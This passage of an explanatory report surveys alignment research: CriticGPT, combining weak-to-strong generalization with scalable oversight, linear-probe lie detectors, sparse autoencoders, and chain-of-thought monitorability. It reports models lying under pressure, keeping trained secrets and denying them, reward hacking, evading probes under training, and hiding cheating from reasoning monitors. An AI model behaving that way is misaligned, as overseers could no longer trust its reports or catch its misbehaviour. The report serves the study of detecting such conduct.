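The Superalignment team's main experiment in this area came out in June 2024, a month after OpenAI dissolved the team. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to review code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT reads a question and an answer, quotes parts of the answer and comments on what is wrong with them. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside a certain directory. Its code checked whether the file's path began with the directory's name. CriticGPT pointed out that a user could get around this check by giving another directory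 a similar name.

The team trained CriticGPT with RLHF, which relies on human ratings, but people who cannot find the bugs in a program cannot easily tell whether a critique has found them. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe what they had done. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, knowing at least one serious problem that a good critique should mention. To keep the bugs from being too easy to find, they also tried to confirm that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse.

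For comparison, other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed the code themselves, spending a median of about 50 minutes on each example. Contractors who did not know who or what had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones in 63% of cases when the errors were ChatGPT's own, and in more than 80% when contractors had inserted them. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many as CriticGPT did.

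CriticGPT also flagged trivial problems and reported nonexistent bugs far more often than people did. People working with it wrote more complete reviews than people working alone and made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone, but their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's. Contractors often deleted its comments and less often added new ones, so they seem to have contributed mainly by filtering out bad claims. Checking one specific claim about a program is easier than searching all of it, so this division of labor could keep working after people can no longer find the bugs themselves, but only as long as they can still check the claims.

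In another test, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had marked as flawless, most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second raters reviewed flawless-rated answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison probably makes CriticGPT look somewhat better than it was, because the 24% covers only answers where it had reported a problem. Still, the original raters had passed hundreds of answers with errors that a person could recognize with the help of a critique.

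If critics help people find more bugs, fewer will go unpenalized during RLHF. But McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a new chatbot trained on the improved ratings wrote better code, because that would have been too expensive. They also warned that critics might introduce consistent biases, which could make RLHF worse. This concern is reasonable given Charikar's theorem, since a student is most likely to inherit errors that are consistent. The study also used mostly short programs and did not cover bugs that spread across several files.

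### Leike's case for combining them

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a blog post about the team's weak-to-strong paper, Leike wrote that either approach could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly, but he expected to need both.

The simplest combination would use scalable oversight first and then weak-to-strong generalization. People would compare a model's answers with the help of AI critics, which should produce better labels than they could alone. Researchers would then use the best weak-to-strong method to train their strongest model as a reward model on those labels, extending people's judgments to harder cases. A similar scheme would start with *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides who won. Developers could also use oversight wherever people can evaluate the work with assistance, and rely on generalization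 only for the rest.

Leike did not like relying on generalization alone, because developers would have to take what he called a "leap of faith" on tasks that nobody can evaluate. They might have plenty of evidence that the method works elsewhere, but a superhuman model would probably be able to tell which tasks nobody could check, and he thought this would be a natural point for it to turn against people. Yang's results suggest a milder version of the same problem, since student models can do worse on unchecked tasks even without being able to tell which ones they are.

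He therefore suggested using weak-to-strong generalization to check models trained in other ways. Developers could train a model with scalable oversight, then evaluate it with a separate reward model trained on human labels using a weak-to-strong method. If the two disagreed, people would know what to investigate. This more modest use does not require complete trust in the generalization.

Many schemes for combining weak-to-strong training with scalable oversight need a reward model that stays accurate when a chatbot is trained against it. During reinforcement learning, a chatbot tends to find any answers that its reward model overrates. Burns and his colleagues measured only how accurately their reward models predicted people's preferences. They did not train a chatbot against one, and Leike named this as an important question that the team had not studied. Later researchers have pursued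 the combination, and *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cites papers on adding debate and other forms of scalable oversight to weak-to-strong training.

Leike's target for the combination was models with up to 10,000 times the effective pretraining compute of a human-level model. He estimated that superintelligence would take more than ten billion times. Plain weak-to-strong generalization might cover a factor of 10, and the relative ease of judging work rather than doing it might cover another 10 to 100. Scalable oversight or other techniques would have to supply the remaining 10 to 100. An automated alignment researcher would then have to find a way to close the much larger gap to superintelligence.

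He described these numbers as a rough guess. The middle factor had some support from experiments with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in which people's ability to judge answers corresponded to a model with roughly 100 to 1,000 times the pretraining compute of one that matched their ability to write answers. But scalable oversight also works largely because judging is easier than doing, so his estimate may count part of that advantage twice.

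He argued more broadly that developers should accumulate as many ways of catching a lie as they can. They could ask a model the same question in different forms, compare its answer to a whole problem with its answers to the parts, or have another copy of it criticize what it said. A model that passed every test would be either truthful or an extraordinarily consistent liar, and each new test would make consistent lying harder. The tests would have to keep ahead of the models' own growing abilities. Most of the tests on Leike's list compare one thing a model says or does with another. The exception is interpretability, which compares what a model says with what researchers can find out about its internal computations.

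## Interpretability, lie detection and honesty

In its call, OpenAI asked whether researchers could use what they learn about a model's internals to build a lie detector. Such a detector might catch even a model that lies consistently enough to pass the other tests on Leike's list.

Researchers have since built several detectors that catch many lies when a model is told to lie, but most do much worse on models trained to keep a secret. Funders still considered the problem open in 2026, when Schmidt Sciences, cofounded by Eric Schmidt, offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for new ways to detect and reduce deceptive behavior (*Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability*, 2026).

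### Honesty and truthfulness

A model is honest if it says what it believes, and truthful if what it says is true. Suppose a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If it answers "Sydney", it is honest but wrong. If someone tells it to mislead a rival quiz team and it answers "Canberra", it is dishonest, even though the answer is true. A lie detector should flag only "Canberra", while a fact-checker would flag only "Sydney".

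Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured honesty and accuracy separately. In 1,500 test cases, they put models under pressure to say something false, for example in a press statement. They also asked each model about the same fact three times in neutral terms. If the neutral answers were consistent, the researchers treated them as the model's belief, and they counted an answer under pressure as a lie if it contradicted that belief.

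Lying was common. Among ten well-known models, the rate ranged from 26.6% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were less honest (−0.60). A benchmark that checked only factual accuracy would therefore have made the larger models look more honest.

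Ren and colleagues did not count evasive answers as lies, so a model could achieve a low lying rate by avoiding the question. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. The prompts pressured the models to lie, so many of these lies may reflect obedience to a user more than any aim of the model's own.

The method has a more basic problem when a model is hiding a goal. The model would give the same false answer to the neutral questions, and the benchmark would record the lie as its belief. Researchers therefore look inside the model for other evidence of what it believes.

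### How a linear probe works

The simplest tool for this is a *linear probe*. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A probe turns one of these lists into a single score. Researchers build a lie-detecting probe in four steps:

1. Record activations. They run the model on many examples and save the activations at one layer.
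2. Label the examples. They mark each one as honest or deceptive.
3. Fit a direction. They find a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for deceptive examples and low for honest ones. Together, the weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far an example lies along it.
4. Set a threshold. They run the probe on ordinary answers and pick a score that only a few of them exceed, often 1%. The probe flags anything above it.

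Suppose a probe reads a layer with only two activations, and its fitted weights are 2 and −1. Activations of 3 and 1 would score 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, and activations of 1 and 2 would score 2 × 1 − 2 = 0. With a threshold of 3, the probe would flag the first example but not the second. The same arithmetic applies to real layers, which have thousands of activations.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, published the best-known probe of this kind in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (February 2025). In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt it at the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers train the probe on simple factual statements, which the model processes under an instruction to be honest or to deceive. They cut the last five words from each statement and train on the five tokens before the cut. To score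 a new answer, they average the probe's scores over all the answer's tokens.

This method finds whatever the instruction to deceive changes inside the model. That could be an intention to say something false or a trace of having read the word "deceive". Researchers cannot tell which from the labels alone, so they have to test the probe on lies produced in other ways.

### Looking for belief without labels

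Labels are also a problem in themselves. People can label only the statements they can check and the lies they asked for.

Before he joined OpenAI, Collin Burns worked on a method that needs no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, started from the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They took yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and gave the model each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". From the activations for each version they subtracted the average for all the versions with the same answer, to remove the obvious difference between the words "Yes" and "No". They then trained a probe to give each version a probability of being true, by minimizing the sum of two terms:

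consistency term = (p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))²

confidence term = (the smaller of p(yes) and p(no))²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for every input, and the confidence term penalizes that.

| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
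| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In another test, the researchers put several wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe on the same model stayed at about 83%. A lie detector should hold up in this way, but the evidence comes from a single model because the wrong answers did not mislead most of the others.

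A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the two terms are not specific to knowledge. A probe can track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter q, by answering p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 when the property holds and the reverse when it does not. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms are zero and the probe gets a perfect score without representing anything about the truth.

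The proof shows only that such probes exist. Training may find the right one if truth is the most prominent yes-or-no feature in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, which is between the two answers, but that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on movie reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. With ordinary prompts, the probes could tell positive reviews from negative ones. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many probes instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. The probes predicted Alice's opinion in a more realistic version, where the prompt described her as an expert on movie reviews whom everyone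 copies and gave her opinion of each review, chosen at random.

The Alice result matters most for lie detection. A model that talks with people probably represents their beliefs as well as its own, and both sets of beliefs are equally consistent. A detector that mistakenly tracked the user's beliefs would flag a model that corrected the user's misconception and pass one that repeated it. Burns's idea therefore also needs a way to tell whose belief a direction represents. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods that search for beliefs by their consistency to have the same problem.

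### Sixteen million features and no lie detector

In June 2024, members of the Superalignment team's interpretability group published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), which improved a more general method than probing. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into a large number of *features*. Researchers then work out what each feature means, rather than choosing a concept in advance as they do with a probe.

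A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that turns a list of activations into a score for every feature, keeps the highest few scores and sets the rest to zero, and then approximates the original activations from the scores that remain. Training reduces the squared difference between the original activations and the approximation. Since only a few features can be active at once, each tends to stand for something fairly specific.

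The largest autoencoder had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4's activations from 40 billion tokens of text. One feature responded to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. The researchers also found a feature for profanity in GPT-2, a much smaller model, and the model swore less when they set that feature to a negative value.

If GPT-4 had a similar feature for lying, developers could watch for it to switch on. Gao and colleagues did not report finding one. They checked whether their features matched known concepts on 61 classification tasks. The closest task to lie detection was TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness rather than honesty, using questions that people and models may answer by repeating common misconceptions. A feature that responded to the topic of deception would not be enough to detect lies, because it would also switch on when a model summarized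 a spy novel.

The autoencoder also lost a lot of information. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the rebuilt ones, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. By an older measure, the autoencoder preserved 98.2% of performance, but that measure's baseline is a model with the activations deleted, which performs so badly that almost any substitute looks good. The autoencoder could be dropping whatever distinguishes a lie from an honest answer. The researchers also trained it on passages of only 64 tokens, about a short paragraph, while a strategic lie may depend on something much earlier in a conversation.

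OpenAI said in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) that many of the features it extracted had no clear pattern, and that a full map of a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features. It hoped to use such features to monitor and steer its models. The work gave researchers a better way to search for a feature that represents lying, and OpenAI released the code for outsiders to use. But the lie detectors researchers have tested most since then are simple probes.

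### How well the detectors work

Goldowsky-Dill's team reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging only 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying what appears to be a mistake in the released code. The probe averages its score over a whole answer, but the code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens. With the threshold set on whole answers, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in the role-playing test, which still makes it a useful detector.

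*Liars' Bench*, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published in November 2025, tested detectors on a wider range of lies. Some came from models instructed to deceive and others from models given special training. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply in the instructed group counts as a lie if the model gets a statement wrong that it gets right without the instructions. In many settings, the detectors did little better than guessing. Wrong labels may have contributed to this. In one setting, Cooney and colleagues used another AI model to check Llama 3.3 70B's answers, and the check contradicted 34% of the labels on supposed lies.

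Cooney and colleagues then ran the most extensive comparison so far. They instructed 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie in response to trivia questions they could answer correctly. They also trained 13 models to keep a secret. One of these had learned to assume that its user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

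The researchers tested four detectors. The first was Goldowsky-Dill's probe. The second, the researchers' own, reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie in the last message?" The third looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The fourth is another AI model that judges the written reasoning and the answer together. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it does not flag. Guessing scores 0.5.

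| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| AI judge | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |

The judge leads on the trained models partly because the researchers kept only training examples in which the secret was visible in the model's reasoning. How far the other three fell is more informative.

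The detectors seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers gave an ordinary model written instructions to keep the gender secret, rather than training it to, Goldowsky-Dill's probe and the unrelated questions still performed close to chance, so those two detectors apparently do not work for this kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the same instructed model, so the training probably weakened the signal that probe relies on.

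The threshold explains part of the drop. On the trained models, Goldowsky-Dill's probe still scored a random lie higher than a random honest answer about 75% of the time (an AUROC of about 0.75). The scores partly separated lies from honest answers, but the cutoff that suited ordinary text was wrong for these models. An auditor could adjust the cutoff using a few confirmed lies from the same model, but auditors don't have these.

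Encouragingly, all four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This may mean stronger models represent their own dishonesty more clearly. But the trend comes only from instructed lies about trivia, and all the trained secrets were in two closely related models.

Researchers also disagree about how much better training data would help. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), which tested models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, attributes much of the fragility of probes to the narrow range of writing styles in their training data. If so, more varied examples should fix it. But when Cooney and colleagues trained Goldowsky-Dill's probe on a more varied set, the median score on instructed lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81, with gains on some models and sharp drops on others. The two results could both be right, because the first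 study varied writing style and the second varied the reasons for lying.

### Why most alarms would be false

A lie detector that rarely flags honest answers can still produce mostly false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose a company runs a detector on 100,000 answers, of which 100 are lies. If the detector has a false alarm rate of 1%, it wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 honest answers. Even if it catches every lie, it flags about ten honest answers for each lie.

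Real detectors do worse. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified claims by AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, close to the perfect score of 1, but it caught only 56.8% of the falsified claims at a false alarm rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. The table applies these rates, and the corrected rate for Goldowsky-Dill's probe, to the same 100,000 answers.

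| Detector | Lies caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe, 1% false alarm rate | 73 | 999 | 6.8% |
| *AgentDecept*'s probe, 2% false alarm rate | 57 | 1,998 | 2.8% |
| *AgentDecept*'s probe, 1% false alarm rate | 19 | 999 | 1.9% |

The figures are only illustrative, because *AgentDecept* counted catches per task and false alarms per turn. Still, they show that a stricter threshold does not always help. Moving from 2% to 1% halves the false alarms but loses two thirds of the correct ones, so an even smaller share of the alarms is correct.

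How much this matters depends on how the company responds to an alarm. If it punished or shut down a model at every alarm, the detector would be nearly useless. If it sent the flagged answers to a reviewer, *AgentDecept*'s probe at the 2% setting would reduce the answers to check from 100,000 to about 2,055, and lies would be 28 times as common among them. The reviewer would never see the 43 lies the probe missed, and she would still have to recognize the other 57, which may be hard if the model knows much more than she does.

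Alarms are also more reliable when lies are common. If a tenth of the answers were lies, about 76% of the alarms at the 2% setting would be real. Lies may be that common when an auditor already suspects a model and questions it about one particular secret.

### Training with a detector

Developers could also use a lie detector during training and lower the reward for any answer it flags. A model can then raise its reward either by lying less or by lying in ways the detector misses. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, studied this problem in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, which is listed in *Lie and deception detectors*, an overview of the field. As the study's title indicates, this kind of training can produce either result.

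*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* cites an example of evasion from work by Gupta and Jenner, in which reinforcement learning reduced a probe's scores to chance while the model kept producing deceptive outputs. Because the probe read the model's activations, the model could evade it without changing what it said. Leike wanted to keep training and validation separate because of this risk. Developers could reserve a second detector for testing, but it would help only if it relied on a different signal from the first.

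In December 2025, OpenAI tried a different use of training, called *confessions*. After its normal answer, a model writes a second text reporting whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and an admission does not reduce the reward for the original answer. The reward therefore gives a model that has taken a shortcut no incentive to hide it in the confession.

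The weak point is grading the confession's honesty during training. A grader that cannot find a fault may reward a confession that leaves it out. RLHF has the same weakness, but confessions may do better if admitting a fault is simpler for a model than inventing a consistent cover story.

A confession is also only as reliable as the model's self-knowledge. Encouragingly, Ren and colleagues found that models often admitted to lying when asked afterwards. But when Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions to the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, it falsely said that it had a hidden objective and that its training had taught it to conceal its motivations. On another set of questions, it falsely confessed to habits 17.5% to 20% of the time, depending on the habit. Two newer Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time, so the problem may shrink as models improve. Cooney and colleagues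 suggest combining the two approaches by using reinforcement learning to train a model to confess when asked whether it lied.

### The lack of natural lies

Nearly all of this evidence comes from lies that researchers arranged. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argued in 2025 that this makes lie detectors very hard to evaluate. The most important case is a highly capable model that lies to protect a goal of its own, and nobody has a confirmed collection of such lies to test a detector on.

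The substitutes may not be lies. A model that follows an instruction to deceive might be playing a part, as an actor does. A model that researchers have trained to say the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might produce the sentence automatically without representing it as false. A detector that doesn't flag this as a lie is correct, but the benchmark will score it as wrong. Cooney and colleagues studied seven families of openly available secret-keeping models and found limited evidence that any of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

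One reply is to test for the belief in a different setting. Cooney and colleagues gave their gender-secret models new tasks in which the user's gender mattered but nobody asked about it. The better of the two base models acted on the belief in 78% of cases and the other in 60%, compared with 49% for a similar model from *Liars' Bench*. A response learned for one kind of question would probably not carry over this well.

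Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a drawback to this reply. Showing that a model believes something it denies is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can include only lies they know how to expose, and a detector may do worse on lies that nobody can expose. Their own models illustrate the problem, since the researchers chose examples by looking at written reasoning, and the detector that reads that reasoning then performed best.

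Another option is to study agents that deceive under pressure without being told to. *AgentDecept* comes closer to this because it tested its probe on records of tasks carried out by Google's Gemini. But the researchers labeled the records based on Gemini's behavior and took the activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed the records afterwards. The probe therefore recognized signs of falsification in the text but could not show what Gemini believed.

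Researchers can also make the test harder by having one team train models to lie and evade detection while another tries to catch them without too many false alarms. If a detector still catches these models, there is more reason to trust it with lies that arise by accident. Cooney and colleagues recommend this kind of test but did not train their models against the detectors. A capable model might also recognize that it is being tested and lie more clumsily than it would in real use.

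The most practical approach is to expect less of lie detectors. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a *strong hope*, that detectors will support claims such as "there is at least a 95% probability that this model does not believe it has goal G", from a *weak hope*, that they will be one useful tool among several in an audit. The strong hope requires proof that the detector tracks belief, and the researchers think this hope is well out of reach. The weak hope requires only that alarms coincide with bad behavior more often than they would by chance, whether or not the model is strictly lying. Researchers can test this on models with known bad behavior without first determining what those models believe.

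## Whether a model's written reasoning shows how it decided

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is much easier to inspect than its activations because anyone can read it. If the text reliably reflected how the model reached its answer, it would be the obvious place to look for a hidden motive. OpenAI named chain-of-thought faithfulness in its December 2023 call, before developers were selling reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering.

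Researchers had known since 2022 that ordinary language models often did better when asked to think step by step, and two papers from 2023 had already tested whether the resulting text explained the answers. OpenAI also had evidence that outsiders did not know about. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that the first results that convinced him reasoning models would scale came in mid-2023. Sutskever, who was chief scientist at the time, probably knew about them, although the call does not mention them.

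A deceptively aligned model would have to work out when it was safe to pursue its real goal. If it did this in writing, a reader could catch it even when its answers looked perfect. A reasoning model may also have less incentive to hide such thoughts in its reasoning than a chatbot has to hide them in its answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, explains that developers mostly reward these models for the final result, not the reasoning. The reasoning can therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to cheat.

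### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithful reasoning reflects what produced the answer, while monitorable reasoning lets an observer detect or predict what the model does.

Suppose a coding agent cannot fix a bug and writes in its reasoning that the tests check only three inputs, so it will put those three answers directly into the code. The reasoning is not fully faithful, because it doesn't mention that a remark about the user being in a hurry made the agent more likely to cheat. But anyone who reads it can still see that the agent is about to cheat.

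A monitor can also fail when it has all the information it needs. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of three AI judges to grade a model's analyses of possible security flaws. The judges saw the code, the model's reasoning, its answer and a reference answer. They correctly graded 42% of the analyses by a 14-billion-parameter model, while marking every analysis correct would have scored 53%. In one case, all three judges accepted the model's false claim that null characters in a piece of text could make a program write past the end of its memory. The functions involved all stop at the same null character, so this could not happen. More faithful reasoning would not have helped these judges, because they failed to evaluate the information they already had.

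Monitorability usually matters more for safety than faithfulness does. Omitting a plan to sabotage the user's work from the written reasoning is far more serious than omitting that a professor's opinion swayed the model's answer to a trivia question. Researchers nevertheless began by testing faithfulness, partly as a substitute for monitorability.

### Planting a hint

One standard test plants a cause and checks whether the reasoning mentions it:

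1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favors a different answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks it is A.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all switched answers

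Suppose a model answers 200 questions and switches to the hinted answer on 60 of them, mentioning the hint in 24. Its faithfulness rate is 24/60, or 40%. The other 140 questions do not count because the hint did not visibly change the answer. But models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason. If 10 of the 60 switches would have happened without the hint, and the model did not mention the hint in any of those 10, the rate is 24/50, or 48%.

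*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early test of this. The researchers put solved examples that favored a particular answer in the prompt. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the result: the models' answers followed the bias, while their reasoning gave a different explanation. Someone who read only the reasoning could not have known about the bias.

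Yanda Chen and colleagues found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that models trained to reason at length still did not report everything that influenced them. Anthropic ran similar tests for the system cards (safety reports) of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, hiding the answer in a fake grading program or in made-up data about the question. It counted the reasoning as faithful only if the model acknowledged using the clue, which models often did not do.

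Reasoning models seem to be more faithful than ordinary ones in how they explain their answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, though the comparison tested only one kind of hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints, by looking for signs such as a model arguing for the same yes-or-no answer to two opposite questions. Reasoning models did better there too, but were not entirely faithful.

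### Editing the reasoning

In the other standard test, researchers cut the model's reasoning short or put a mistake in it. If the model still gives the same answer, the answer probably did not depend on the part they changed.

Lanham's team tried this on a 175-billion-parameter chatbot with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. One question said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those people own at least four, so the correct answer was 7.2%. The researchers changed the 24% in the model's reasoning to 20% and let it continue. It calculated 6%, which was not one of the choices, and picked 4.67%, so in this case it was clearly using the written reasoning.

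They also cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. The full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Without reasoning, the model could already answer most of the science questions, including 96% of the easiest set, but only 28% of the algebra problems, so it seems to have relied on written reasoning mainly where it needed to.

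Written reasoning may show less about how more capable models decide, because they need to write less down. On seven of the eight test sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter one. In a separate test on addition, reasoning had less effect as the models grew and the sums became easier.

Two further edits tested whether the written reasoning helped the model in some hidden way. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the model was not benefiting merely from extra time to compute. Having another model paraphrase the reasoning barely changed accuracy, so the exact wording probably did not encode hidden information.

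A model can pass the editing test and still fail the hint test. For example, a hint might lead it to write a one-sided argument that then entirely determines its answer. Editing the argument would change the answer, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. The reverse can also happen, because a model that settles on an answer immediately might still explain it accurately afterwards. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to see the model's real reasoning, so their tests can rule out particular kinds of unfaithfulness but cannot prove that reasoning is faithful.

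### When the model has to write it down

The way language models work could explain the results on easy and hard questions. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed series of layers. According to Korbak and colleagues, a transformer can send a result from a late layer back to an earlier one only by writing it out as a token and reading it in again. If a task takes enough steps that each depend on the last, the model therefore has to write some of them in its chain of thought. People can usually understand these steps because the model learned to write from human text, but the architecture does not guarantee this.

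A model may also write down reasoning that it could have done internally. Korbak and colleagues call this a *propensity* to think out loud, as opposed to a *necessity*. Propensity is less reliable, since a model could stop writing its reasoning down if it detects that someone is reading it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested the difference in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It first repeated Anthropic's clue tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got the same results. All these clues were simple enough for the models to use without writing anything, so there was little reason to expect them to appear in the reasoning. METR then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, some of which could be deciphered only by doing a calculation or solving a puzzle. It paired them with math problems that the model had failed ten times out of ten, and asked for a number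 instead of a multiple-choice answer, so that the model could not succeed by guessing.

METR also used a looser standard, which counted reasoning as faithful if it contained every major step. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and a model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This reasoning counts as faithful because it shows the calculation, even though the model lied about where the numbers came from. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. The stricter standard required models to admit to using the clue, and they did not do so reliably even when the clues were hard.

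The written reasoning often revealed that a model had used a clue even when it didn't faithfully show how the model decided. METR had another model read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and judge whether the first model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs without one. The detection rate was about as high for clues that the models never needed to reason about. As with lie detectors, most alarms would be false if the behavior were rare. If one run in a thousand used a clue, there would be about 38 false alarms for every correct one.

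These results may be somewhat optimistic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on them. That prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often. But Arav Dhoot found a similar pattern in 11 models from six families while replicating a study by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The models followed simple hints without mentioning them at well above the baseline rate, but did so with complex hints only at about that rate. The difference between simple and complex hints therefore does not depend on METR's prompt.

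### Reward hacking and the risk of training against it

Using a clue is only a stand-in for the behavior that developers worry about, such as *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in its training to earn a reward without doing the task. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that models often wrote in their reasoning that they intended to cheat, sometimes as plainly as "Let's hack". They also found that a monitor could catch more cheating by reading the models' reasoning than by watching their actions alone.

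Baker and colleagues warned against penalizing the model for such thoughts, because it can learn to keep them out of its reasoning and go on cheating. Developers would then no longer be able to detect the cheating by reading the reasoning. The same risk arises when developers train a model against a lie detector.

OpenAI says it avoids the most direct form of this mistake. In a job advertisement for a monitorability researcher, it says it monitors its largest reinforcement learning runs and uses what it finds to improve its reward functions and training environments, "without directly training against a CoT monitor". The monitor's assessment of a model's reasoning therefore does not directly lower the model's reward.

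Korbak's paper, whose authors include several OpenAI researchers, describes ways in which training can still affect the reasoning indirectly. The same parameters usually produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give acceptable answers may also make its reasoning look more acceptable. A penalty for length may make the model skip important steps. Even fixing the flaws that a monitor reveals could do harm over many training runs, because developers would tend to fix only the cheating that appears in the written reasoning. This last problem applies to the practice OpenAI describes, though that practice puts much less pressure on the reasoning than punishing bad thoughts does. Ignoring the flaws would be worse, since the model would continue to earn rewards for cheating.

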